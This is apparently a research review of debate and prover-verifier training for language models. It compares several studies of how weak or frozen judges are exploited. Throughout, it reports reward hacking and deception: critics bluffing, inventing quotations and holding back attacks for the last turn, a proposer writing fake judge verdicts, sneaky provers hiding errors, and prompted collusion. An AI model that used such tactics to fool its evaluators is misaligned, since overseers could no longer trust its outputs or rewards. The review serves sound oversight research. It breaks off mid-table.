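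A dishonest critic weakens the reward, and its dishonesty may also spread to other tasks. In their post on debate training, Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that rewarding a model for getting around its instructions may make it more willing to do so in general. Their example is a coding agent that earns reward by altering the tests it is supposed to pass. The same worry applies to a critic rewarded for bluffing, particularly when the same weights also produce the proposals. Rising accuracy on mathematics cannot rule this out, because a model can solve problems correctly and still have learned to mislead people elsewhere. Wells and colleagues would have liked to measure honesty as well as accuracy, but found honesty harder to define.

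### Two flaws in the rules

Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the debate more than the choice of judge. The critic earns reward only when the judge rejects the proposal, with no added reward for honesty. The critic also speaks last in both protocols. Because the same tactics appeared with both judges, the researchers expect similar behaviour with other models and tasks. However, they tested only two judges, one dataset and one debater model, which is a narrow basis for that prediction.

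The critic benefits from speaking last because it can tailor its attack to what the proposer has written, and the proposer cannot answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* provides independent evidence that order matters. It compares turn-based debates with simultaneous ones, and reports a significant bias towards the second speaker in the turn-based debates.

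One proposed fix is to have both players write their final statements simultaneously, so that the critic cannot adapt its last speech to the proposer's. But the critic could still agree at first and attack at the end, and the proposer would have to anticipate objections the critic had not yet made. A rule against new objections in final statements would address this more directly, if the judge could enforce it.

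Another proposal is to penalize the critic heavily when the proposer shows that a critique is unfounded. This would make bluffing risky. But if the same weak judge decides whether the proposer has succeeded, the proposer has a reason to make valid critiques look unfounded, and a critic that expects to lose such disputes may stop reporting real errors. The penalty works only if the judge is better at assessing a reply to a critique than at assessing the critique itself.

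Developers could also reward the critic for agreeing with correct answers. In the prompts they used without training, Elasky and colleagues told both players that they would win if the critic recognised a correct solution, and told the critic that it would lose if it disagreed with a solution the judge found correct. In training, the judge's verdict would have to stand in for the truth, so both players could earn reward by persuading the judge to accept a wrong answer. This would remove the critic's incentive to reject every answer, but it would bring back the central problem of judge-only training, with a second model helping to persuade the judge.

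The judge's instructions could also be improved. The judge chose among three verdicts, and Wells and colleagues are unsure whether they had defined these well for mathematics. Clearer criteria might make it harder for a critic to win by calling a correct solution incomplete. Another option is to limit how much the critic can write, as Kenton and colleagues did. Wells and colleagues don't know whether such changes would together make the protocol robust or whether each fix would expose a subtler failure.

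### The case for frontier models as judges

Much of the research on debate uses a weak judge to imitate people overseeing systems more capable than themselves. Wells and colleagues now think AI companies may prefer to use their most capable models as judges. Companies tend to regard their newest models as no less aligned than earlier ones, and Wells and colleagues cite Anthropic's assessment of Claude Fable 5 as an example. If the companies are right, developers who choose an older, weaker judge because they trust it more would give up capability without getting a more trustworthy judge.

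Wells and colleagues argue that developers can be confident in such a judge only on tasks where people can settle the small claims at which debates end, because there developers can fine-tune the judge until it does at least as well as people. A frontier judge might also provide good rewards on harder tasks, but only if its judgement generalises well. They still see value in experiments with weak judges, though they suggest that studies of people judging hard debates with AI assistance may be a better way to learn about human oversight.

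Their own comparison only partly supports this case. The stronger judge resisted the critic's tactics for longer, which is useful if developers can stop training in time. But it was already so accurate on these problems that the runs could not show whether debate helps a strong judge, and it still rejected more correct answers as training went on. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something else in the training process prevents it. A frozen frontier judge also matches the debaters only at the start of training, because they keep learning from its verdicts while it stays the same. Wells and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may need to keep training the judge as well.

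## Google DeepMind's comparison of debate with judge-only training

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported debate runs in which the judge stayed reliable for much longer than it did without a critic. They used a more capable policy and harder problems than Wells and colleagues, whose critic had learned to persuade a small judge to reject correct answers. The proposer also became more accurate than in judge-only training. But the result depended on limiting each critique to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, the critic fooled the judge and the proposer's accuracy collapsed.

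### Models, problems and instructions

The policy, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, had learned from example responses before it trained against the frozen Flash Lite judge. The problems came from a proprietary collection that resembles the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. Half of the problems were used for training and the other half for evaluation.

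The judge got 66.7% of the held-out problems right when it solved them itself. The policy started slightly below that level and overtook the judge after a little training. Kenton and colleagues wanted to imitate a developer that uses its previous model to judge its next one. The set-up is less like people overseeing a far more capable system, because the judge and policy have similar designs and training data.

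Solutions and critiques each took up about half of the training. The word limit applied to critiques and rebuttals but not to solutions or private reasoning. The deduction grew with the number of words over the limit.

The experimenters instructed the judge to ignore persuasive language and decide only whether the final answer was correct. This is harder than it sounds because the final answer may be right even if the judge finds a flawed step, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage, since Irving and colleagues had imagined a judge who only needs to settle one small step.

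Under the default prompt, called "Honest Broker", the critic should confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that change the answer. The prompt describes misleading the judge as a failure of the critic's role. Under an alternative prompt, the critic should present the strongest evidence against the solution. If it can't find an error, it should direct the judge to the part that most needs checking rather than call the solution correct.

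### Accuracy with and without a critic

In judge-only training, the reward kept rising while the judge became less reliable, as measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient. The proposer's accuracy peaked early and then fell. With a critic, the reward rose less and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy took more training steps to peak but then stayed close to that level.

| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of the 95% interval |
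|---|---|---|---|
| Judge-only | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Verifiable reward | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

With one more decimal place, the performance gap recovered is

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}=\frac{2.11}{4.67}\approx 45\%$$

The policy started a little below 66.7%, so at their peaks judge-only training had gained about 6 points, debate about 8 and the verifiable reward about 11. Small errors in these peaks could substantially change the estimate that debate recovered 45% of the gap, because it divides one small difference by another. The estimate would be about 66% if the true peak under the verifiable reward were at the lower end of its interval, or about 23% if debate's peak were at the lower end of its interval instead.

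Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training. Training for too long did little harm in these debate runs. The results table gives only the peaks, not the difference at the end of training, when debate's advantage should be largest.

The researchers do not know exactly why debate reached a higher peak. They suspect that a reliable judge lets the policy keep learning mathematics longer before persuasion becomes the easier way to earn reward.

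### What the proposer learned without a critic

The judge-only proposer learned to write its own verdicts, adding comments to its solutions in the name of the judge or of a critic, although that run had no critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did at 60%. This behavior may have come from the prompts, because the judge's instructions mention an absent critic and the prompt for writing solutions describes an opponent who will look for errors. The proposer also took mathematical shortcuts, wrote in an authoritative tone and claimed that some problems were faulty.

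In one problem, a boss places nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. Letter 8 is typed before lunch, and the question asks how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The proposer answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 always arrives before the secretary types anything else. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the remaining letters are typed, and including these cases gives 704. The proposer followed its argument with made-up remarks from a critic who finds no flaws and a judge who calls the logic clean. The real judge repeated the proposer's assumption and accepted the answer.

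The judge's weights stayed fixed during training, but its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Only the solutions had changed, so they must have led the judge to check less. A developer could watch for this without knowing the right answers by monitoring the length of the evaluations, although short evaluations are not always bad.

### What the players learned in debate

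With a critic present, the proposer developed none of these habits except the shortcuts and an occasional claim that a problem was faulty. The judge worked through the solution and the critique step by step.

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. It had learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped or not justified, which the judge found convincing. It also objected to ambiguities in the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These objections sometimes won a few of the eight votes but seldom a majority. The critic behaved the same way with either prompt, because it earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution.

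In one debate, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. It derived a lower bound for one quantity and assumed that the bound could be reached. The critic pointed out that, at the bound, an equation that needs three positive solutions has only one real solution. The judge checked this and rejected the proposer's answer of about 15.86, and the true minimum is about 15.97. In another debate, the critic claimed that a correct solution misused the rule for geometric sequences, and the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the claim. Kenton and colleagues chose these transcripts as illustrations, so they don't show how often the judge was right.

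A steady win rate can mean that neither player is learning or that both are improving at the same pace. To tell which was happening, the researchers matched saved versions of each player against slightly earlier and slightly later versions of the other. Newer proposers won more often against a given critic until about 40% of the way through training, and newer critics did better against a given proposer until about 25%. Neither improved consistently after those points.

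The researchers saw no clear sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues had feared, in which debaters forget how to expose lies because no one is lying. But the versions they compared were only 5% of a training run apart, so they could have missed a slower cycle.

### A critic trained on the right answers

Because the critic stopped improving so early, Kenton and colleagues tested whether it could improve further. They froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the correct answers to compute its reward. One version rewarded the critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, and the other rewarded it when the judge reached the correct verdict after reading its text.

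The critic learned to classify solutions well, so the policy can recognise many errors, but the critic was slow to learn how to lead the judge to the right verdict. The judge may have been too noisy to give the critic useful feedback, or too unlikely to change its initial verdict. Elasky and colleagues' judges, by contrast, ended up about as accurate as the critics whose text they read.

The critic's task in the second version was also harder than in an ordinary debate, because the critic had to persuade the judge to accept right solutions as well as to reject wrong ones, including right answers that followed from flawed reasoning. The slow progress still suggests that a better critic alone would not close the remaining gap to the verifiable reward. A judge that is hard to persuade is less likely to accept false objections, but it also ignores some true ones.

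### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Because a judge that can solve most of the problems itself doesn't need much help, Kenton and colleagues repeated the comparison with a weakened version of the same judge. It could not reason in private and had to explain its verdict in fewer than 50 words. They also added a format in which the proposer answers the critique before the judge decides.

The judge was most reliable with a critique and a rebuttal, less so with only a critique, and least with neither. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, the proposer's accuracy almost matched what the normal judge had produced with only a critique. In preliminary tests, adding a rebuttal brought no benefit with the normal judge.

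The handicapped judge started out less reliable than the normal judge. With a rebuttal, however, its reliability declined at about the same rate as the normal judge's did without one. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may affect final accuracy more than the starting reliability does, although low reliability also slows learning.

The transcripts are less encouraging than the accuracy figures. When the critic had the last word, it relied mainly on bluffing. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. The judge was easily swayed. When the proposer could reply, it also used bold type and capitals, and it accused the critic of bad faith, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

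The rebuttal both added a turn and gave the proposer the last word. In Wells and colleagues' four-turn debates, the critic spoke last and learned to hold back its attack until nobody could answer. Together, the two experiments suggest that speaking order may matter more than the number of turns, but neither varied the two separately. A program could also have caught the invented quotations by searching the solution for them, as the software in the QuALITY debates checked quotations against the story.

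### Players prompted to mislead

If debate rewards honesty, it should be able to correct a policy that starts out with instructions to deceive. Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. In some runs they also told the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict, which meant defending wrong solutions and attacking right ones.

Accuracy started much lower than usual because the proposer followed its instruction to give wrong answers. It sometimes gave itself away, in one case by writing in its visible solution that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. In another case, from early in training, it showed that its own method found no solution and then gave 1,024 as the answer. The judge first stated wrongly that 1,024 was the known answer to the problem, then recalculated and rejected it.

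During training, the proposer gradually began to ignore the instructions in its prompts and solve the problems properly, and its peak accuracy came close to that of the ordinary runs. The researchers think solving a problem correctly was an easier way to win than hiding an error. Debate again reached a higher peak accuracy than judge-only training and kept the judge more reliable.

When both players had misleading prompts and the judge was handicapped, the critic kept claiming arithmetic errors that did not exist, and the judge kept accepting these claims. The proposer still reached about the same peak accuracy as with ordinary prompts. Together, the misleading prompts amount to an instruction to collude, because they tell the proposer to write wrong answers and the critic to defend them. The reward discourages this, since a critic that helps a wrong answer win loses votes.

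A prompt is a mild test, however, because reward can easily teach a model to ignore it. Kenton and colleagues leave tests of models that have learned deceptive behaviour through training to later work. In their post about the research, they warn that AI systems that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge. They hope to avoid this by starting debate training with models that do not yet collude.

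### Simpler remedies that failed

Debate is more complicated and takes more compute than judge-only training, so Kenton and colleagues also tried simpler ways to improve judge-only training. First, they asked the judge to pick the better of two solutions to the same problem, hoping that a correct solution would make the faults of a wrong one easier to see. But the policy learned to exploit the judge faster than before. The judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness, and forced choices may make this worse. When both solutions are wrong, an ordinary judge can reject both and give neither an advantage, but a judge that has to choose always rewards one, possibly only because it is more persuasive.

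The second remedy required the proposer to write numbered steps of limited length, so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that following the format took effort the policy would otherwise have put into the mathematics.

Another experiment found that a formatting rule can also encourage the behaviour it is meant to prevent. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained models to answer questions from supplied documents, with rewards based on simple measures of word overlap. The models learned to copy the documents instead of answering. The copying rate was 0.99 with a penalty for bad formatting, which was meant to stop such gaming, and 0.27 with text cleaning alone.

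Kenton and colleagues also ran preliminary debates against a critic that did not learn, and others in which the judge could declare a draw. Neither did better than judge-only training. The researchers conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. This fits Arcadia Alignment's suggestion that a stronger critic matters only once the proposer is under more optimisation pressure than best-of-N selection applies. That suggestion could explain the apparent conflict with Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments, where an unoptimised critic helped as much as an optimised one.

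The fixed critic may also have been poor, since untrained critics in the main runs often conceded, and a critic that never learns will keep conceding to persuasive mistakes. The paper describes the fixed-critic runs in one sentence, without accuracy curves or the number of runs, so they are weak evidence that joint training is essential.

### Training on a fifth of the problems

Kenton and colleagues repeated judge-only training and the verifiable-reward run with 20% of the training problems. In both cases, the reward on those problems rose faster than with the full set, but accuracy on the held-out problems was lower.

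Training on only 20% of the data hurt the policy with the verifiable reward more than the judge-only policy. A policy trained on an answer key has to learn mathematics that carries over to new problems, and the smaller set gave it less to learn from. What the judge-only policy learned carried over more easily, so the researchers think judge hacking generalises better than mathematics. Even with all the training data, the gap in reward between training and held-out problems was much larger for the policy with the verifiable reward.

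A few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore affect a policy's behaviour on many others. This also makes comparing training and held-out scores less useful as a safety check. Developers normally treat a gap between the two as a sign that a model has learned something that will not generalise, but a policy that has learned to fool the judge shows little gap because it fools the judge on new problems too.

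### How much the comparison can bear

The paper gives a probability of 99.87% that debate has a higher peak than judge-only training. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 0.7 points for the difference, so the difference of 2.1 points is three standard errors, which matches that probability. But the calculation treats all attempts as independent, although attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. Kenton and colleagues say this makes the probability overconfident. If the correlation reduced the effective number of attempts to a quarter, the difference would be 1.5 standard errors and the probability would fall to about 93%.

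The calculation also doesn't fully account for differences between training runs. The three judge-only runs differed only in their random seeds. Three of the four debate runs used different word limits, and the fourth used a different prompt, so no debate setting has more than one run. The researchers justify pooling the debate runs by reporting that they varied about as much as the judge-only runs. Even if every debate run had peaked above every judge-only run, that order would occur by chance one time in 35 if the methods were equally good. Having only one run with the verifiable reward makes the 45% more uncertain.

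The researchers also used the same samples to find when each run's accuracy peaked and to estimate that peak, so luck tends to inflate the estimates. The effect may be slightly larger for debate, because its accuracy stays near the maximum for longer and more stretches could be picked as the peak.

The learning rate is a more serious difference between the methods. Kenton and colleagues set it four times lower for debate, to keep the training of two players stable, and only half of each debate batch trained the solutions. After the same number of steps, the debate proposer had therefore been optimised less than the judge-only proposer. Debate could have seemed stable partly because its decline had not started yet.

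Slower learning probably does not explain the whole difference between the debate and judge-only runs. If a quarter of the learning rate means a quarter of the speed, the end of a debate run corresponds to a point 25% of the way through a judge-only run. The judge-only proposer's impersonation rate was close to 90% by then, so some impersonation should have been visible late in the debate runs, but the researchers did not see it. Slower learning should also delay a peak without raising it, although a lower learning rate can sometimes lead to a better policy. The paper does not include the obvious control, a judge-only run at the lower rate.

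Outsiders cannot easily run that control, because the problems and the learning algorithm are proprietary. Accuracy held until the end of training, but the paper reports progress as a percentage of each run instead of a number of steps, so readers cannot tell how much training that was.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's preference for long texts. They add in their post that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. They now think that a critic will learn to fool the judge unless the rules restrict it.

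A judge that rejects almost everything would normally only slow learning, so the collapse in accuracy needs a further explanation. The few solutions that still won may have been wrong more often than right, or the updates that trained the critic may have damaged the proposer, which shares its weights. The researchers do not say which happened.

Model judges' preference for long texts is well documented. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, Google's guidance warns that model judges prefer longer answers and give too much weight to formatting. It adds that judges may give higher scores to related models, which matters here because the policy and the judge are both Gemini models.

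The strength of the preference depends on the judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik found that two Gemini models and a Llama model favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. A debate with another judge might therefore need a different word limit or none. All five models were also sensitive to style and mostly preferred formatted text to plain prose, which a word limit doesn't address. With a limit of 150 words, the critic in Kenton and colleagues' runs used more bold type and emphatic language, and it occasionally dominated the debate, although the proposer's accuracy remained stable. Removing the formatting before the judge reads the critique would take little work.

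With a 100-word limit, a critic may be unable to explain a subtle error, so the judge may accept a wrong solution that a longer critique would have exposed. Short critiques suit mathematics because a critic can often identify a wrong step in one sentence. A critic may need more words to explain why a summary of a long document is misleading or to describe a hidden weakness in a research plan.

Choosing the limit is also easier when the correct answers are known. Kenton and colleagues did not use the answers to train the policy in their main debates, but they could see accuracy collapse without a limit and hold steady with one. A developer without known answers would still notice that critiques were growing and that the critic won almost every debate, but would find it much harder to notice that a limit was so tight that it concealed real errors.

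### The defence of a dishonest critic

In their post, Kenton and colleagues defend using a critic that lies, arguing that the one answer developers keep should have survived the strongest attack available. The critic also has the advantage of reading the solution before it writes, but they see some benefit in this because it forces the proposer to write solutions that are convincing from the start.

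When both players had misleading prompts, the critic's made-up claims made the handicapped judge less reliable but did not lower the proposer's peak accuracy. With the normal judge, the critic's aggressive style at 150 words did not visibly reduce accuracy either. In each case, right solutions must still have received more votes than wrong ones on most problems.

This defence fails for the runs that collapsed without a word limit. The critic in those runs had the same incentive and the same kind of judge, and only the permitted length differed. A dishonest critic is therefore harmless only if right solutions keep their advantage despite its false objections. The researchers concede that their critic fell short of the determined attorney they had in mind. It looked for real mistakes, but it also filled its critiques with capital letters and demands that the judge reject the solution. The comparison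 with an attorney is also limited because real attorneys may not invent quotations, even when they argue for a guilty client.

A critic that learns to bluff may also become dishonest on other tasks. This worry is especially relevant here because the default prompt tells the critic never to mislead the judge, but the reward trains it to do so. Nobody measured whether this training changed the proposer's behaviour on other tasks.

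The alternative prompt would reduce this conflict because it openly asks the critic to argue against the solution. Using it would have no downside, since it led to the same behaviour in training. But the prompt does not permit lying, so a critic that fabricates errors would still be disobeying it. Training the critic as a separate model would keep its learned behaviour out of the proposer's weights, but would double the memory that training requires.

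## Training or replacing the judge

In Kenton and colleagues' runs, a frozen judge stayed reliable only while a word limit constrained the critic, and Wells and colleagues suggested that developers may need to keep training the judge. Three other designs change who decides. In one, a weak model learns from true labels how to read a debate, then labels data for a strong model. In another, developers retrain a small verifier every round on wrong answers written to fool earlier versions of it. The third, called RLAC, replaces the judge of arguments with an outside check on whether the critic has found a real error. All three designs use information about the truth that a debate judge doesn't have, which matters when interpreting their results.

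### Learning from a weaker model's labels

A strong model trained on a weak model's labels might copy the weak model's mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) tested this with models from the GPT-4 family, as a small-scale imitation of people supervising a model more capable than themselves.

1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, which made it the weak supervisor.
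2. The supervisor labelled examples it had not seen.
3. They fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included.
4. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

Performance gap recovered here runs from the weak supervisor's accuracy to the ceiling, not from judge-only training to the verifiable reward.

Students almost always outperformed their supervisors. Burns and colleagues attribute this to the large model's earlier training, in which it has already learned much of what the task requires, so the labels only have to bring that out. On language tasks such as judging sentiment or common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, an extra training term that reinforced the student's own predictions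 raised the figure from about 25% to nearly 80%. But students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, which is what a reward model does.

When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. The over-optimisation in judge-only training looks similar but has a different cause. Here, the supervisor labels each example once and never reads anything the student writes, so the student can copy mistakes in the labels but can't search for new ways to fool the supervisor. The theoretical analysis in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly finds that the supervisor has to be accurate and well calibrated, and that the student should not train for too long on the supervisor's labels.

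### Adding a debate to the weak model's input

In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) used debate to improve the weak supervisor. Their strong model was Qwen-14B and their weak model was Qwen-7B. They took up to 20,000 examples from each dataset and split them in half.

1. Two copies of the strong model debate whether a proposed answer is correct. One argues that it is, the other argues that it isn't and lists flaws in the first argument, and the first replies.
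2. The program attaches the transcript to the question and the answer.
3. The weak model trains on this longer input for the first half of the data, with true labels.
4. Steps 1 to 3 run four times with different random seeds, which produces four weak models that have each read different debates.
5. The four models label the second half of the data, and the program averages their probabilities.
6. The strong model trains on the averaged labels.

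If the four weak models give an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.8 of being correct, the label is their average, 0.7. The misleading debate behind the 0.3 lowers the label but leaves it above 0.5.

The true labels in step 3 separate this design from a debate with a frozen judge. A debater attacks every answer, right or wrong, so the weak model can't use the presence of an objection to tell which answers are wrong. If emphatic language is equally common in attacks on right and wrong answers, training does not teach the weak model to rely on it. The debaters are prompted models that receive no reward, so a misleading argument that wins does not become more common in later debates.

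The datasets cover science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), everyday reasoning about short texts (CosmosQA) and people's preferences between chatbot replies (AnthropicHH). Every row of the table except the first gives the strong model's accuracy.

| Source of the labels | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model's own accuracy, no debate | 90.0 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 48.8 |
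| Weak model, no debate | 91.5 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 49.5 |
| Weak model with consultancy | 91.5 | 87.8 | 88.3 | 49.3 |
| One weak model with debates | 91.7 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 49.5 |
| Four weak models sharing the same debates | 91.8 | 88.3 | 88.4 | 49.7 |
| Four weak models with different debates | 92.6 | 88.7 | 88.8 | 50.2 |
| True labels (ceiling) | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 50.8 |

With four sets of debates, the strong model recovered 57% to 77% of the gap, compared with 30% to 51% when the weak model had seen no debate. These percentages look large because the gaps are only two to four points wide. In raw accuracy, the full method added 0.6 to 1.1 points. On AnthropicHH, guessing would score about 50%, and even the model trained on true labels got only 50.8%, so recovering 70% of that gap means very little.

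Most of the gain also depends on several debates. A single weak model with debate transcripts improved the strong model by 0.2 points at most. Lang and colleagues suggest that a small model can't make full use of a long transcript, and that different debates about the same question bring out different arguments. They don't make clear whether the consultancy baseline also used four models. If it used one, the fair comparison is with a single debate-trained model, which was ahead by only 0.1 to 0.4 points. A third baseline, market-making, in which a debater argues against whichever answer the weak model favours, did about as well as consultancy. The paper gives no margins of error, and differences this small could be due to chance.

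Longer debates did not help. Accuracy fell after three turns, because Qwen-14B had trouble following long transcripts and its instructions.

This evidence supports debate as an aid to labelling more than as a training reward. The strong model learned to classify answers and never wrote any for the weak models to read. If a developer used one of these weak models as the judge in reinforcement learning, the proposer and the critic would start writing text unlike the transcripts the judge had learned from, and the judge would need new true labels to stay accurate.

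### A verifier that trains against deception

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) built that kind of retraining into their method in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They wanted a strong model at OpenAI to write solutions that a weaker reader could check. Their game has no critic. A large model, the prover, writes a solution to a grade-school mathematics problem, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely the solution is to be correct. The prover is prompted to be either "helpful", writing correct solutions that convince the verifier, or "sneaky", writing wrong solutions that convince it.

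In each round, a fresh verifier first learns to score right solutions above wrong ones. It trains on equal numbers of both, drawn from the original model and the provers of earlier rounds. A fresh prover then trains against this verifier with reinforcement learning. Only the growing collection of solutions carries over to the next round. The verifier and the prover train on different problems, but training either one requires the correct answer to every problem.

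The prover's reward combines the verifier's score with the answer key. The program subtracts from each solution's score the average for all solutions written for the same problem in the same role. A solution that scores below the average gets a reward of −1. A solution that scores above it gets the difference as its reward if it fits the role, and minus the difference if it doesn't. The table shows four examples with invented scores and an average of 1.

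| Solution | Verifier's score | Score minus average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, very convincing | 3 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Right, convincing | 2 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Right, unconvincing | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

A frozen judge would give its highest reward to a convincing wrong solution. In a prover-verifier game, such a solution earns the helpful prover its lowest reward, and the next verifier trains on similar solutions from the sneaky prover.

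In theory, if the verifier commits first and the provers respond as well as they can, a stable outcome exists exactly when the helpful prover always gives correct solutions that the verifier accepts and no prover can get a wrong solution accepted. The proof assumes that provers can produce any solution, so the result is not guaranteed for language models.

### Harder to fool, easier to read

The sneaky prover's errors became subtler. One wrong solution from an early stage, to a problem about how many glasses of lemonade someone has left, begins by discussing the meaning of the word "lemonade". In a problem from a later stage, two flatmates need to paint 1,150 square feet, and a gallon covers 400. The solution uses the right method but miscalculates 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons instead of three and puts each flatmate's share at $100 instead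 of $75. Both solutions received high scores from their verifiers.

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find convincing wrong solutions. Kirchner and colleagues also tested the verifiers against separately trained attackers that did not share weights with the helpful prover. When the verifier had a hundredth as much training compute as the prover, none of the attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps after the first round. Verifiers with a thousandth as much compute as the prover remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks for several more rounds.

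One variant comes close to judge-only training with a judge that keeps learning. The prover was not assigned a role and was rewarded only with the verifier's score, so only the verifier trained on the answer key. In each round, the prover eventually learned to fool the verifier, and the prover's accuracy collapsed. The next verifier trained on the solutions from that collapse. In later rounds, the collapse generally took longer, and against some verifiers of intermediate size the prover eventually failed to find an exploit within 8,000 steps. This is the best evidence that retraining a judge can delay judge hacking, although the tasks were easy and the retraining used correct answers throughout.

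The verifier's size affected training, which is relevant to the proposal to use frontier models as judges. A very small verifier, with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, made training unstable. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round in the main game. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model similar to itself, though they can't rule out poor training settings as the cause. A developer who uses a copy of the policy as judge, and retrains it as the policy improves, might have the same problem.

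A verifier trained on true labels can also learn the wrong thing. When the reward put correctness ahead of persuasiveness, the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed distinct styles. Kirchner and colleagues think the verifier then learned to predict correctness from style, without doing any mathematics. Its robustness no longer improved steadily. A debate judge trained on labelled transcripts could learn the same shortcut, associating a certain writing style with right answers.

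In their main human study, Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 people to judge solutions in 45 seconds each and analysed about 16,000 judgements. Solutions from a prover trained only to get the right answer became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately and more slowly. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge over the rounds. By the end, people could check them about as well as the starting model's solutions, and more of the helpful prover's solutions were correct. The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other* reports that people made nearly twice as many errors judging solutions from the prover trained only for correctness as they did judging the helpful prover's.

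The evidence that people also found later sneaky solutions harder to judge is weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

### What readable solutions cost

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They note that they may have overestimated the tax, because their reward made the prover use the same text to solve the problem and to explain the solution.

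In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) first train a solver for correctness alone. They then freeze it and train a second model, the translator, to turn its solutions into a form that a weaker model can check. The solver's training therefore doesn't reward giving up accuracy for readability. A debate proposer that reasons in private before writing a visible solution already partly separates solving from explaining, but the same policy, trained on the same reward, produces both the reasoning and the solution.

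This game relies on an answer key, which limits what we can learn from it about debate. On problems with known answers, a developer who cares only about accuracy could use the key directly as a verifiable reward, and in these experiments that worked better than the game. The verifier is useful because it makes solutions checkable. Kirchner and colleagues hope that this readability will carry over to problems without a key, but they trained on only one dataset and did not test whether it does.

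### A critic that must name one error

Many tasks have no single answer to compare with a key. A biography can contain thirty factual claims, and a program has to work on an unlimited number of inputs. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), short for reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic, trains a critic to choose what to check. The critic names one thing it expects to be wrong in the proposer's output, and an outside validator tests it. If the error is real, the critic earns 1 and the proposer 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed.

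An answer is fully correct only if it passes every possible check, so its worst result tells us whether it contains an error. The critic's job is to find that worst result:

$$\max_{\text{proposer}}\;\min_{\text{critic}}\;\text{average of } R(\text{answer},\text{check})$$

*R* is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. If one of thirty claims is false, checking a random claim has a one in thirty chance of finding it, while a perfect critic always finds it. If all thirty claims are true, no critic can earn any reward.

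In the biography task, the critic writes a short reason, the number of a sentence and the claim it disputes. Before training, for example, the critic responded to an eight-sentence biography of the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud by disputing the opening statement that she is a prominent scholar based in the United States. After training, it disputed the sixth sentence's claim that she was the first woman to lead a Friday prayer in a major American mosque, objecting that the prayer took place in a church hall in New York.

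To judge such an objection, the validator first checks that the sixth sentence makes the disputed claim. This stops the critic from inventing a quotation, as critics did in Kenton and colleagues' runs with a weakened judge. The validator then looks up the claim in Wikipedia, and the critic earns a reward of 1 if Wikipedia contradicts it. The validator ignores the critic's reason, so writing it more forcefully doesn't increase the reward.

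The proposer writes ten biographies of each person, and the critic disputes four claims in each. Biographies that pass every check become the preferred examples for DPO, and those that fail any become the rejected ones. The critic trains the same way on its successful and unsuccessful objections.

### Fewer checks and more accurate biographies

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on eight-sentence biographies. The training set covered 120 people and the test set 50.

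| Training | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims | Share correct | Checks used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
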